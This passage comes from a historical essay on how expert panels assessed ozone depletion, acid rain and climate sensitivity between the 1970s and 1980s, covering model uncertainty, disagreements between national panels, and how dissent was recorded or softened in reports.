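A loss of 6% was just inside the wide range of 1979 but outside the narrower one, to which Schiff's panel had given a 75% probability. One such miss does not show that the odds were wrong, but the inputs are stronger evidence. *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), an industry paper written for the UN by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, noted that several of the new reaction rates lay well outside the error limits that the Academy had used in 1979. The aircraft modellers had had the same problem with HO2 + NO.

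By 1984, Reason reports, the Academy had concluded that total ozone might even increase. Modellers were by then simulating increases in several gases at once, including carbon dioxide, which cools the stratosphere and so slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The change from a predicted 7% loss to a possible gain was not simply a correction, because Gutowsky's panel had studied a different question.

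Estimates of total ozone loss changed far more than the theory did. Cicerone wrote that field measurements had supported every element of Molina and Rowland's original hypothesis, and he saw no serious doubt that chlorine would attack ozone strongly at about 40 kilometres. He could not predict the total change in ozone with much confidence, because gains below about 25 kilometres might offset the losses higher up. He expected the best estimates to keep oscillating.

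### The British report of 1979

Britain's Department of the Environment had published its own report in 1976 and issued another in 1979, the same year as Schiff's. Its scientific advisers used three models, from the Meteorological Office, the Harwell research laboratory and Oxford University, which gave eventual ozone losses of 11, 13 and 16%. Their best estimate was 13%, but Harwell's result ranged from 6 to 22% depending on the assumed vertical mixing of the air. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the British doubted the significance of such estimates because scientists understood ozone depletion so poorly.

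| | US Academy, 1979 | British report, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases assumed | 1977 rate | 1973–1976 average |
| Eventual ozone loss | 16.5% | 13% |
| Loss already caused, by calculation | About 2% | 0.7 to 1.3% |
| Increase in harmful ultraviolet | 44% at middle latitudes, for a 16% ozone loss | 12% worldwide, weighted for sunburn, for a 13% ozone loss |
| Uncertainty since 1976 | Narrower | Wider |

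The European Commission asked the atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur to compare the reports. He found that the calculations on the two sides of the Atlantic were compatible, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980). The Americans and the British disagreed instead about one-dimensional, or single-column, models. The Americans trusted them because they reproduced the natural atmosphere fairly well. The British objected that a single column cannot represent sudden warmings of the stratosphere or the large waves that move air between latitudes, so a model that worked for today's atmosphere might not work for a disturbed one. Narrowing the range of rate coefficients could not settle this dispute, because it was about structural uncertainty.

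The British also had some results from two-dimensional models, which include latitude as well as height. These showed the greatest percentage loss in late winter at high latitudes, and only about a quarter as much at low latitudes. This pattern greatly reduced the estimated harm, because the winter sun in the far north is weak and ozone loss there lets in little extra ultraviolet. This probably explains part of the gap between the two ultraviolet figures in the table. The rest may come from how each side weighted different wavelengths, since the correct weighting was poorly known.

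### Why the panels disagreed

Having a national CFC industry was evidently not enough to make a panel sceptical. Britain had CFC manufacturers, including Imperial Chemical Industries, but the United States had several too, including Du Pont, and the American panels gave the more alarming figures. Industry may still have influenced what governments did with the results. The American panels also had links to business. A Dow Chemical employee and a retired Du Pont employee sat on the boards that oversaw the Academy's 1982 study, though neither belonged to the committees that wrote it.

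Each body's task and membership probably mattered somewhat more. The Academy worked for agencies that had to decide whether to regulate, and a single global percentage for ozone loss, with stated odds, suited them. The British assessment drew on groups that were building two-dimensional models and could see what single-column models left out.

The best-documented difference is over standards of proof, especially how soon instruments could test the forecast. The Academy thought that monitoring could not reveal a human effect on global ozone until the loss reached about 5%. If all releases stopped then, the loss would still grow to about 7% some 15 years later. The British and French thought they could detect a loss of about 2%, so they expected observations to confirm or refute the models much sooner. Because they expected an earlier warning, they could reasonably ask for more proof before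 acting.

The European Commission leaned towards waiting. It called a five-year delay reasonably acceptable, but admitted that modellers would not solve their methodological problems in that time.

### The UN committee's agreed text

In 1976 UNEP's governing council called a meeting of experts to review the ozone problem and agree on how to coordinate research. They met in Washington in March 1977. The resulting Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer held its first meeting that November (Munn, 1978, *First Meeting of the UNEP Coordinating Committee on the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*). Governments, UN agencies, the International Council of Scientific Unions and the manufacturers' association all sent experts.

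When the committee met in Paris in November 1979, it had both new national reports. It agreed on an eventual ozone loss of about 15%, between the British and American figures, and noted that the models implied a loss so far of about 2%, too small to detect. The conclusions of the full assessment mention "some difference of opinion between the delegates" about how much confidence the forecast deserved, but do not identify the delegates or explain their reasons. The executive summary gave the 15% figure and mentioned unexplained discrepancies between models and measurements, but left out the delegates' disagreement over the forecast.

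The committee changed its drafting method little in later years. According to UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Session* (1980), members chose to form three working groups rather than amend a consultant's paper. The whole committee then discussed the groups' texts until it reached consensus. At the opening of that session, the Dutch environment minister told the scientists that it would be unrealistic to expect indisputable evidence of depletion in the near future, but he argued that governments could ask for an assessment of the risk. The representative of the European Economic Community suggested keeping at least part of the discussion to scientific matters.

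The committee gave its October 1981 assessment to the lawyers and officials who were starting to negotiate an ozone convention. The negotiators then had a common text, but national bodies kept publishing their own reports, and scientists did not produce a full joint assessment until 1985.

### Research paid for by the manufacturers

The CFC industry began paying for research before anyone had accused it of harming the ozone layer. In July 1972 Du Pont invited other manufacturers to a seminar on what became of the gases, and 15 companies agreed to fund a programme. The programme's own summary, *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), reports that they had committed $16.9 million by June 1985. Almost a third went on atmospheric measurements. A panel with one voting member from each company directed the research and had reviewed about 580 proposals. Universities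 did much of the work, and some of it directly addressed the disputed points. For instance, J. W. Birks used industry money at the University of Illinois to measure how fast chlorine nitrate forms.

Outside scientists also depended on the companies for production figures, which were needed to calculate future ozone loss. The UN committee accepted these figures as accurate to within 5%. The 1978 figure later rose from 709,100 to 735,300 tonnes. This revision was within the 5% margin, but it reduced the reported fall in production since 1974 from 17% to 14%.

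One association funded research, supplied data and argued against early regulation, sometimes at the same meeting, which made it harder to trust. Its 1981 paper for the UN committee put the eventual ozone loss at 5 to 7%, a figure supported by Cicerone's independent estimate. Its policy argument was weaker. The association maintained that statisticians could already detect a 1 to 2% change in total ozone over a decade, so governments could put off regulation until they had either a reliable theory or a measured decline.

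The UN committee's experts were less confident about detection. In UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1983), they accepted a detection threshold of 2% on statistical grounds but thought it might be as high as 4% after allowing for the weather. They also saw a problem with relying on total ozone. The total had shown no overall change of more than 2% since 1958, but balloon measurements indicated that ozone between 2 and 8 kilometres had risen by about 20% since 1967 in northern temperate latitudes. This increase could have been masking a loss in the stratosphere, which measurements of the total alone would have missed.

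## Acid rain assessments in Europe and North America, 1972–1984

Sulphur emissions fall back to the ground within days, sometimes into a neighbouring country's lakes. Panels on acid rain therefore had to judge which countries were polluting which others, as well as how much harm the acid did, and the governments that appointed them were often on opposite sides. Ozone panels did not have to trace pollution between countries, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere and affect the ozone layer in the same way whichever country releases them.

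Sweden was the first country to raise the issue of acid rain. In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that acid rain amounted to a "chemical war" between countries. A year later, according to *The Need for Expert Judgment* in *Discerning Experts* (2019) by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, rain samples from across Europe showed that the area receiving acid deposition was growing. Sweden had also proposed the UN environment conference held in Stockholm in June 1972, and it prepared a case study on sulphur for the delegates, *Air pollution across national boundaries* (1971). The Swedish preparatory committee appointed the experts who wrote the study, led by the meteorologist Bert Bolin, and two Swedish ministries published it. A British or German official could easily object that the country claiming the damage had picked the experts.

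### A table of senders and receivers

The next study included countries that might be the source of the sulphur. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich Western countries, began a joint programme in 1972 at Scandinavian urging and reported in 1977. Its scientists mapped Europe's sulphur emissions and used weather data to calculate where the wind carried the sulphur and where it came down. They compared the results with samples from aircraft and about 70 ground stations.

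A calculation of this kind can follow each country's emissions separately. The results form a table called a source–receptor matrix, with a column for each emitting country and a row for each receiving country. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Sulphur landing in | From Northland | From Westland | From Southland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Westland | 1 | 50 | 9 | 60 |
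| Southland | 2 | 15 | 40 | 57 |

Northland gets 50 of its 60 units of deposition from abroad. If it halved its own emissions, its deposition would fall by 5 units, or 8%. If Westland halved its emissions, Northland's deposition would fall by 15 units, or 25%. Northland therefore needs a treaty, while Westland has much less to gain from one. These calculations assume that each entry is proportional to the emissions of the country at the head of its column, an assumption that North American scientists later disputed.

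A permanent programme, EMEP, took over from the OECD study and was still producing such tables decades later. *Computing Source-Receptor Matrices with the EMEP Eulerian Acid Deposition Model* (Bartnicki, 1999) describes the method and gives each country's sulphur and nitrogen imports and exports for 1997. EMEP's organisation helps explain why governments that distrusted each other could use its results. Countries took their own measurements, and a centre at the Norwegian Institute for Air Research assembled them, according to the institute's own later review (NILU, 2000). Norway was one of the countries complaining about imported acid, so it mattered that the data did not come from Norwegian instruments alone and that a sceptical government could check the model against its own stations.

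The emissions data were the weak point, because each government reported its own. A country that understated its emissions would lower every figure in its column. Measurements could reveal a large understatement, because the model would predict less sulphur downwind than was measured, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from ordinary model error.

IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute, credits the Swedish case study and the OECD results with preparing the way for EMEP, which started work in 1977. A Soviet initiative and strong Norwegian support then led to negotiations on a convention, which 34 countries from East and West signed in 1979. They promised only to limit air pollution and, "as far as possible", gradually reduce it. In 1985 many of them agreed to cut sulphur by at least 30% from 1980 levels, but Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States did not sign.

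Agreed figures did not by themselves make governments act. West Germany and Britain had opposed binding cuts during the talks on the convention. West Germany, which imported more than half its acid deposition, changed sides in the early 1980s after the public became alarmed about dying forests. Yet assessors had much weaker evidence about forests than about lakes. *The Need for Expert Judgment* compares seven assessments from 1976 to 1981. Five of the seven discussed forests, and all five reported little or no evidence of damage but described it as possible.

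All seven assessments in the same comparison attributed acid deposition mainly to human activity and accepted that it travelled long distances, but Europe and North America already differed on whether scientists could link emitting areas to receiving areas. The three European assessments concluded that they could, while the North American ones either did not address the question or found too little evidence. The OECD considered its transport models reliable in 1977, whereas an American federal task force in 1981 did not trust such models. Part of the difference arose because two of the North American bodies had concentrated on ecosystems and paid less attention to the air.

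### The US–Canada work groups

In August 1980 the United States and Canada signed a Memorandum of Intent to negotiate a treaty on cross-border air pollution. More sulphur came down in eastern Canada than Canadians emitted there, so sulphur from the United States could account for a substantial share. The memorandum set up joint work groups, with equal numbers from each country, on environmental effects, emissions and their control, the movement of pollution through the air, and possible strategies. The groups had until January 1982 to finish their work, using whatever information was available.

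Courtney Riordan, an American participant, recalls in *Acid Deposition* that the two sides accepted common figures for emissions and the cost of controls, and even agreed on how accurately regional models could predict changes in deposition. Both sides thought too little was known about the effects on crops, forests and building materials, but they agreed that sulphur from the air had probably acidified a few hundred lakes in the United States and about 100 in Canada.

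The Canadians and Americans could not agree on how many other lakes were affected. Scientists had concentrated on known trouble spots, such as the Adirondack mountains of New York and southern Ontario. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these lakes to the whole region because they considered its soils and rocks similar enough. The Americans refused because they believed that nearby metal smelters had damaged many of the sampled lakes, and that soils varied too much from one district to the next. These objections were reasonable, but they left policymakers with a count of known acid lakes and no estimate of the total.

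The groups also disagreed about a target. Canadian scientists wanted to report that limiting sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kilograms per hectare a year would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. They had found acid lakes where the figure was above 25 to 35 kilograms and none where it was below 20. The Americans pointed to acid lakes in Norway and Sweden that received as little as 10 kilograms. Those lakes may have had less capacity to neutralise acid, or they may have also received more sulphur as gas and dust, which the Canadian figure did not count. The Americans preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acid at each of seven levels from 10 to 40 kilograms and let policymakers choose.

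The American proposal would have given readers more information, but it required a reliable formula relating deposition to lake chemistry, which the Americans themselves said nobody had. It also fell short of the charge, which asked the groups to propose the reductions "necessary to protect identified sensitive areas". Those reductions depend on how many lakes a government is willing to lose, which Riordan considered a political question. He had a stake in the matter, since he also managed part of the new ten-year US research programme on acid rain.

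The negotiations broke down during 1982. Canadian scientists had expected a signed agreement around the start of that year, but the Reagan administration wanted more research before committing to controls that might cost $4 billion a year. The group on environmental effects printed separate Canadian and American conclusions on the disputed points.

### Does halving emissions halve deposition?

Opponents of controls could accept that sulphur acidified lakes and still doubt that cutting emissions would help much. Sulphur dioxide has to react with an oxidant in air or cloud water before it becomes sulphuric acid. If 100 units of sulphur dioxide meet only enough oxidant to convert 60, they produce 60 units of sulphate. If power stations then halve their emissions, the remaining 50 units can all react, so sulphate falls only from 60 to 50, or by a sixth. Scientists call this response nonlinear.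 With plenty of oxidant, the response is linear, and halving emissions halves sulphate.

A widely used model by Rodhe, Crutzen and Vanderpol predicted a marked nonlinearity in the air. One of its oxidants was hydroxyl, the same fragment of water that had caused so much trouble in the ozone forecasts. Laboratory work then suggested that hydroxyl starts the conversion but comes back at the end:

SO2 + OH → HSO3

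HSO3 + O2 → SO3 + HO2

HO2 + NO → OH + NO2

The SO3 reacts with water to form sulphuric acid, and the regenerated hydroxyl can react with another molecule of sulphur dioxide. When modellers included a sequence like this in the calculation, most of the nonlinearity disappeared.

In 1983 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence on emissions and deposition in eastern North America. Its charge did not cover lakes or forests. According to the National Academies summary, the committee found "no evidence for a strong nonlinearity" in the relationship between long-term average emissions and deposition. It relied more on measurements than on models. Thirteen years of weekly samples from Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire, showed no sign of a strong nonlinearity.

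The committee's other argument compared sulphur with nitrogen. Nitrogen oxides turn into nitric acid quickly, and the acid dissolves readily in cloud water. If a shortage of oxidant had been limiting the conversion of sulphur, rain should have contained less sulphate relative to nitrate than expected from the emissions. But the average ratio in rain was close to the ratio in the emissions and varied little over a large region. This evidence was indirect and depended on the nitrogen chemistry being right.

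The committee acknowledged the gaps in its evidence. Hubbard Brook was the only North American site with a reasonably reliable long record. The only direct evidence of strong nonlinearity came from 25 years of European measurements, and changes in methods and laboratories made those trends uncertain. Nobody had measured dry deposition across the region, so *Empirical Observations and Source-Receptor Relationships*, the National Academies' chapter on field data, estimated it from concentrations in the air. By those estimates, dry deposition of sulphur exceeded wet deposition in parts of the Ohio River valley. The Canadian target for rain and snow had left out dry deposition.

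The committee concluded that sulphate in rain at a given place should fall in proportion to the sulphur arriving there, if the weather and other pollutants stayed the same. It could not work out how much of that sulphur came from each source. In terms of the European table, it accepted that the entries in a column would shrink in proportion to emissions, but it did not trust anyone's figures for the entries. Governments could therefore expect a uniform cut across eastern North America to work, but they could not predict the effect of cutting more deeply in Ohio than in New York. This mattered because much of the fight in Congress was about which states should pay.

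This removed one of the main scientific arguments for waiting, but it did not show that controls were worth their cost. In December 1984 Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office described the remaining choice as one between the risk of further damage that controls might have prevented and the risk of economic harm from controls that might prove unnecessary (GAO 1984).

### The White House review panel

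The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also wanted an American review of the US–Canada work groups' findings, and in 1982 it set up a panel under William Nierenberg. Nierenberg, a physicist, directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and was already chairing a National Academy committee on climate. According to the Harvard Crimson's *An Acid Reign* (March 1984), President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, appointed the panel.

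According to the LitCharts guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, Nierenberg chose most of the panel's members himself, including Sherwood Rowland, the chemist who had raised the alarm about CFCs, and Gene Likens, who had studied acid rain at Hubbard Brook. The exception was the physicist S. Fred Singer, whom the guide describes as the White House's own appointment. But the book itself, in an extract on the blog Sceptic Watch (2012), says the White House office "suggested" Singer to Nierenberg.

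The panel released an interim statement in June 1983. Its members considered acid rain a serious problem and wanted sulphur emissions reduced without waiting for complete knowledge. The statement was awkward for the Reagan administration, which wanted more research first, because the White House had appointed the panel. The Crimson credits the statement and another report that month with changing "the whole complexion of the conflict".

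Singer argued that there was not yet enough evidence to justify government action. This contradicted the main recommendation, and any wording that covered both positions would have made the recommendation meaningless. The final report of 1984 therefore included his argument as an appendix under his own name.

The executive summary caused a longer quarrel. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway allege in *Merchants of Doubt* that Nierenberg softened its message after the other members had approved it, without telling them. Kastens (2011, *In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"*), who had studied at Scripps while Nierenberg was director, notes that this account relies on panel members quoted in the book, and found the book's case fairly compelling. The complaint dates back to at least 1984, when the journal *Science* ran an article headed "Acid rain report allegedly suppressed".

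Nierenberg's relatives objected to the book's account in a letter to *Nature*. Oreskes and Conway (2010) answered in *Difference between interim and final acid-rain reports* that the family's evidence was a newspaper quotation based on the interim report, while the book's accusation concerned the final report. They maintained that Nierenberg had worked with the White House office to weaken the final report, and cited White House documents and his papers in the Scripps archives.

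One of Nierenberg's sons replied to Kastens under her essay. He pointed out that the panel had publicly called for immediate sulphur cuts a year before the trouble over the summary, and that the final report also called for them. He added that his father had defended this position in the press while serving the Reagan White House. He called the "mess" over the summary's production unfortunate.

These replies are good evidence against the claim that Nierenberg buried the panel's main conclusion. They do not answer the narrower charge, because a report can still recommend cuts after someone has made its summary less urgent. Nierenberg's son did not deny that something had gone wrong with the text. Oreskes and Conway have the stronger case about the changes to the text, because they cite documents and the complaints of other panel members. Nierenberg's motives are harder to establish. Kastens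 reports that Oreskes ruled out money and attributed his conduct to a Cold War physicist's fear that environmentalism would lead to heavy regulation and then socialism. Nierenberg's public support for sulphur cuts in 1983 does not fit that explanation very well.

### Three ways to record dissent

The parallel texts of the US–Canada groups showed exactly where the two sides disagreed, which was on the number of acid lakes and the amount of sulphur that lakes could tolerate. Researchers could measure both. In 1984 the US research programme began a survey designed to produce the statistical estimate of the number of acid lakes and streams that the American scientists had said was missing. But the texts grouped scientists by nationality. An American who accepted the Canadian extrapolation had no place to say so, and a reader could reasonably suspect that each delegation was defending its government's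 negotiating position.

Singer alone signed the appendix containing his dissent, so readers could see who disagreed, and the majority's recommendation stayed intact. A phrase such as "some experts disagree" would have hidden the fact that only one member had signed. Readers could not tell from the signature that the White House had put him forward. An appendix also gives a report's opponents something official to quote, though they could have quoted Singer anyway.

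Readers cannot tell from a report alone that its wording was softened. The UN ozone committee left its delegates' disagreement out of its executive summary in 1979, but a careful reader could still find it mentioned in the full conclusions. On the acid rain panel, if Oreskes and Conway are right, even the members did not know how their summary had been changed until it was too late to object. Historians had to reconstruct the changes from drafts and letters more than 20 years later.

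## The Charney panel and the estimate of climate sensitivity, 1977–1982

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the scientists who assessed it in the late 1970s did not have to work out whose emissions landed where. Measurements also left no doubt that it was increasing, from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. The scientists had to judge how much the planet would warm as a result, and they relied on a handful of new computer models to do so.

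The National Academy of Sciences took up the subject in *Energy and Climate* (1977), a volume of essays by a panel under the oceanographer Roger Revelle. Each author was responsible for his own essay, and Revelle and the parent committee for the overview. The panel first suspected that heat and particles from cities and clusters of power stations might disturb the weather worldwide. It later concluded, according to *Overview and Recommendations*, that carbon dioxide had the greatest potential to change the global climate.

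The committee's chairmen expected four to eight times as much carbon dioxide in the air by the late 22nd century, and average warming of more than 6°C. They thought the climate might limit the use of fossil fuels before anything else did. They warned that the models' estimates were "just as likely to be too low as to be too high", but did not say how large the error might be.

### The physicists' own model

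The next to try was JASON, a group of scientists, mostly physicists, who usually advised the US government on defence. They had become interested in climate on their own and held a summer study in 1978 under the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald. They built their own model instead of judging the specialists' models. It started from the balance between sunlight and outgoing heat at each latitude, then let heat move towards the poles. *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979) reported that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2.4°C on average, with 0.7°C at the equator and 10 to 12°C at the poles.

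The physicists were frank about their inexperience. They thanked a long list of specialists, each of whom, they wrote, knew far more about the field than they did, and they admitted that their model did not treat clouds adequately. The specialists were still not won over. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, draw on a history of JASON to report that climate scientists regarded the subject as their own territory and thought the "little physics project" too simple. (The article's first author is the son of William Nierenberg, who worked on the JASON study and later chaired the White House acid rain panel.)

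The specialists had a point. Within months, an Academy panel noticed that an interim JASON report put the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide at 6 to 8 watts per square metre, when careful calculations gave about 4. If the physicists used 6 to 8 watts to get their 2.4°C of warming, the same model would have given only 1.2 to 1.6°C with the correct heating. Their result was close to those of the larger models, but perhaps only because two errors partly cancelled.

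### Five days at Woods Hole

In July 1979 President Carter proposed spending $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and shale. Making and burning this fuel releases more carbon dioxide than burning ordinary oil. JASON had advised against far-reaching action on carbon dioxide for the time being, but MacDonald, writing in the Washington Post for himself and not for JASON, argued that subsidies for synthetic fuel would be a mistake. Senator Abraham Ribicoff noticed the article and asked the Academy's president for guidance, as did the White House science office.

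Because the matter seemed urgent, the chairman of the National Research Council approached Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, directly. Charney added a study to the end of a summer meeting of the Academy's Climate Research Board. His group met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July, and some members kept consulting each other over the following weeks.

The panel had eight members besides Charney. Akio Arakawa, Robert Dickinson and Cecil Leith had worked on atmospheric models. D. James Baker, Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch were oceanographers, and Richard Goody was an expert on atmospheric radiation. Bert Bolin had led Sweden's case study on acid rain. The board's chairman, Verner Suomi, explained in the foreword that the Academy had looked beyond the board's membership, hoping to find "unbiased viewpoints", although Charney belonged to the board.

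Most of the evidence came from two modelling teams, one led by Syukuro Manabe at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton and the other by James Hansen at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. None of the panel's nine members worked at either laboratory, though Arakawa had helped to build an earlier model in Los Angeles from which the Goddard model descended. The other eight could therefore look for faults in the two models without defending their own work.

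The modelling teams had something to gain. In *Charney's Puzzle*, Hansen (2024) recalls taking part by telephone, as "a voice from a black box" on the meeting table. His model was coarse and unpublished, and he was only beginning to understand its feedbacks. He wonders whether Charney's approval helped persuade NASA to fund his group soon afterwards.

### One physical question

The group's charge was to identify the main premises behind current understanding, quantify the uncertainty, and summarise the carbon dioxide issue for policymakers. Hansen thinks this wording would have allowed broad advice on energy policy. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) addressed the much narrower question of how the climate would respond if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. The group did not consider itself competent to forecast human society, and an international committee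 had just reviewed how carbon moves between air, sea and forests.

The panel narrowed the question further by focusing on the warming after the climate had fully adjusted to doubled carbon dioxide. Hansen says it also kept the ice sheets fixed. He considers both choices inspired, because the panel knew little about how fast the oceans would warm or the ice would melt. Its members guessed that the oceans might delay the warming by several decades. According to Hansen, researchers realised within a few years that the delay depends on climate sensitivity and can last for centuries. An assessment of the warming expected by a certain year would have become outdated much sooner.

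Officials had to decide about synthetic fuel, but a figure for eventual warming did not show when the problem would arrive. In October 1979, before its staff had examined Charney's study, the White House science office asked for another because it wanted to know how far off the problem was. The Charney group's one observation directly about timing was that if the oceans delayed the warming, people might see no clear sign of it until a large change was already inevitable. Suomi's foreword warned more bluntly that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", but neither the foreword nor the report recommended any action.

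### From 4 watts to 3 degrees

Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat that the Earth radiates to space by about 4 watts per square metre. The planet then absorbs more energy than it emits and warms until the two are equal again. Charney's group thought the 4-watt figure was accurate to within 25%, because researchers had tested the methods used to calculate it against laboratory measurements.

The Earth emits about as much heat to space as a perfect radiator at −19°C, or 254 kelvin. For each degree of warming, such a body emits an extra 4σT³ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. This is about 3.7 watts, so 4 extra watts require about 1.1°C of warming. The group rounded this to 1°C. Hansen gives 1.2°C, the usual figure from fuller calculations, which account for how the atmosphere differs from a perfect radiator.

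Feedbacks then contribute a fraction f of the final warming W, so W = 1.2 + f × W. Rearranging this gives the formula used earlier, W = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f).

| Feedback fraction f | Final warming | Where the value appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2°C | No feedbacks |
| 0.2 | 1.5°C | Bottom of the 1979 range |
| 0.4 | 2.0°C | Manabe's global model, with clouds held fixed |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C | Hansen's model, counting only water vapour, snow and ice |
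| 0.6 | 3.0°C | The group's best estimate |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C | Hansen's model with its clouds included |
| 0.73 | About 4.5°C | Top of the 1979 range |

The two models gave fairly similar results for water vapour, snow and ice. Clouds accounted for most of the difference between them. In Hansen's model, cloud cover shrank slightly as the world warmed, letting in more sunlight. This raised f by only 0.2, but because f was already 0.5, the increase added 1.6°C of warming. Hansen's team took three years to separate these effects, so Charney's group had to judge the models without this breakdown.

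### Two accounts of the range

The group first made an estimate from simple physics. Water vapour roughly doubled the direct warming, and snow and ice added somewhat more. Allowing for uncertainty in both, they got a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C, with 2.4°C as a likely value. They then examined five runs of the three-dimensional models, only one of which had been published.

| Run | Seasons | Clouds could change | Warming for doubled CO2 | How the group obtained it |
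|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | No | No | About 3°C | Published paper |
| Manabe 2 | No | Yes | About 3°C | Manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | Yes | No | About 2°C | Private communication |
| Hansen 1 | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | No | Yes | 3.9°C | Private communication |

The first two Manabe runs covered only part of one hemisphere and used simplified continents. The third quadrupled carbon dioxide, and the group halved the resulting warming. The group set aside results from a British model because that model fixed the sea surface temperature in advance, which largely determined the result.

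The members then looked for reasons to distrust each team's number. In Hansen's model, columns of moist air rose too high, which probably exaggerated the warming from water vapour and cloud. In Manabe's they did not rise high enough. Snow and ice reached too far from the poles in Hansen's first run and not far enough in two of Manabe's, which would also make Hansen's result too high and Manabe's too low. The group therefore used 2°C, from Manabe's runs, as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's, as an upper bound. It subtracted only 0.5°C from the lower bound because it had found no sign of a strong feedback that would reduce the warming. It added 1°C to the upper bound because high clouds were so poorly understood. This produced the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C.

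RealClimate's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), a post on a blog by climate scientists, gives a shorter version of events, in which Charney averaged 2°C from Manabe and 4°C from Hansen and then added half a degree of margin. Both calculations put the top of the range at 4.5°C, the report's by adding 1 to 3.5 and the blog post's by adding 0.5 to 4. The members could have settled on the numbers first and worked out their reasons afterwards, and the arithmetic would not show it.

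The report is still the better evidence, because it dates from the time and contains specific criticisms of each model that the story leaves out. But the story is right that the range relied heavily on two teams' models and on the group's judgement of their errors. The members themselves described their bounds as "at best informed guesses".

They were less clear about how confident they were. Their summary gives 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C, a statistical term for a margin that has an even chance of containing the true value, but in a later chapter they write that they believe the warming "will be" in the range. Hansen recalls Charney explaining afterwards that the range had at least a 50% chance of being right. Schiff's ozone panel, which reported the same year, gave explicit odds. Many readers of Charney's report must have taken the range as a firmer limit than he intended.

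### Looking for what the models had missed

The ozone forecasts of the 1970s had kept changing because chemists found compounds they had overlooked and reactions they had measured wrongly. Charney's group tried to guard against this kind of structural error. Its members examined every known process that might counteract the warming, such as an increase in low cloud. They also talked to scientists outside the two teams, including Richard Lindzen of Harvard, who later became a prominent critic of high estimates of warming. They reported that they had tried but been "unable to find" any neglected effect that would make the warming negligible, though they admitted that they could never be sure there was none.

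The panel's search for overlooked processes was limited to what nine people and their advisers could think of in a few weeks. Its conclusion was persuasive because the large models gave warming of a similar size to an estimate from radiation and water vapour that anyone with some physics could follow. An overlooked process would have had to be strong enough to cancel several well-understood ones. The members claimed much less about clouds. They called cloud modelling one of the weakest links, and pointed out that modellers could tune their clouds to match today's climate without making them respond correctly to more carbon dioxide. They did not trust the models' regional forecasts at all.

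The most immediate criticism was of how the Academy had set up the study. When the Climate Research Board met on 18 October 1979, its members were unhappy that people were treating Charney's report as the board's official position, even though the Academy's president had said otherwise when he sent it out. Nierenberg and colleagues found in the minutes that the board objected to the "hurried and irregular procedures employed in its organization" and wanted its members more fully involved in future. The board's own chairman, however, had praised the Academy for looking outside the membership. The study's independence from the board may have made the report more credible to outsiders, but it also made the process less legitimate in the eyes of the board, whose name was on the report.

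### The 1982 review

The board followed a more orderly procedure when another Academy committee, set up to study the whole carbon dioxide question, asked for an update of Charney's work. Joseph Smagorinsky, the director of the Princeton laboratory where Manabe worked, chaired the new panel. It met three times in 1981 and covered some subjects Charney's group had left out, such as other greenhouse gases and particles in the air.

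The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), which shares its main title with Charney's report, lists nine panel members and three invited experts. Four of the nine members, Manabe, Hansen, Smagorinsky and the Princeton ocean modeller Kirk Bryan, came from the two laboratories whose results Charney's group had judged from outside. Members of Charney's group also reviewed the draft. The panel therefore knew the models extremely well, but it was a poor test of whether people new to the question would reach the same answer. The panel left the range at 1.5 to 4.5°C.

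One reason for the update was that two recent studies, one by Sherwood Idso and the other by Reginald Newell and Thomas Dopplick, had estimated far less warming, roughly a quarter of a degree. Both concentrated on the energy balance at the Earth's surface. Most of the extra heating from carbon dioxide goes into the air above, which then warms the ground by sending down more heat and holding more moisture. A calculation that includes only the small direct change at the surface therefore misses most of the warming.

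Smagorinsky's panel gave these critics more attention than a consensus report usually gives outsiders. It discussed their work at length, explained why it considered the studies "flawed and incomplete", and let the critics review its draft. Smagorinsky wrote in the preface that they "remain unconvinced", so readers could see who disagreed and roughly why. Unlike Singer on the acid rain panel, the critics were not members and had no section of their own, so readers saw their arguments only as described by a panel that rejected them.

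### Why the range lasted

The IPCC kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in its reports of the 1990s and in 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* calls the range "remarkably stable" and notes that some people have asked why scientists made so little progress.

van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley, in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), offer an answer that is partly social. Knowledge of the climate changed a great deal after 1979, they argue, while assessors kept the same two numbers and adjusted what the numbers meant. The range served as an anchor that held together modellers, officials and other specialists with different needs, under what they call an "implicit social contract". Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, cites the case as a particularly stable example of a boundary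 object, an idea that different groups can share although each uses it in its own way.

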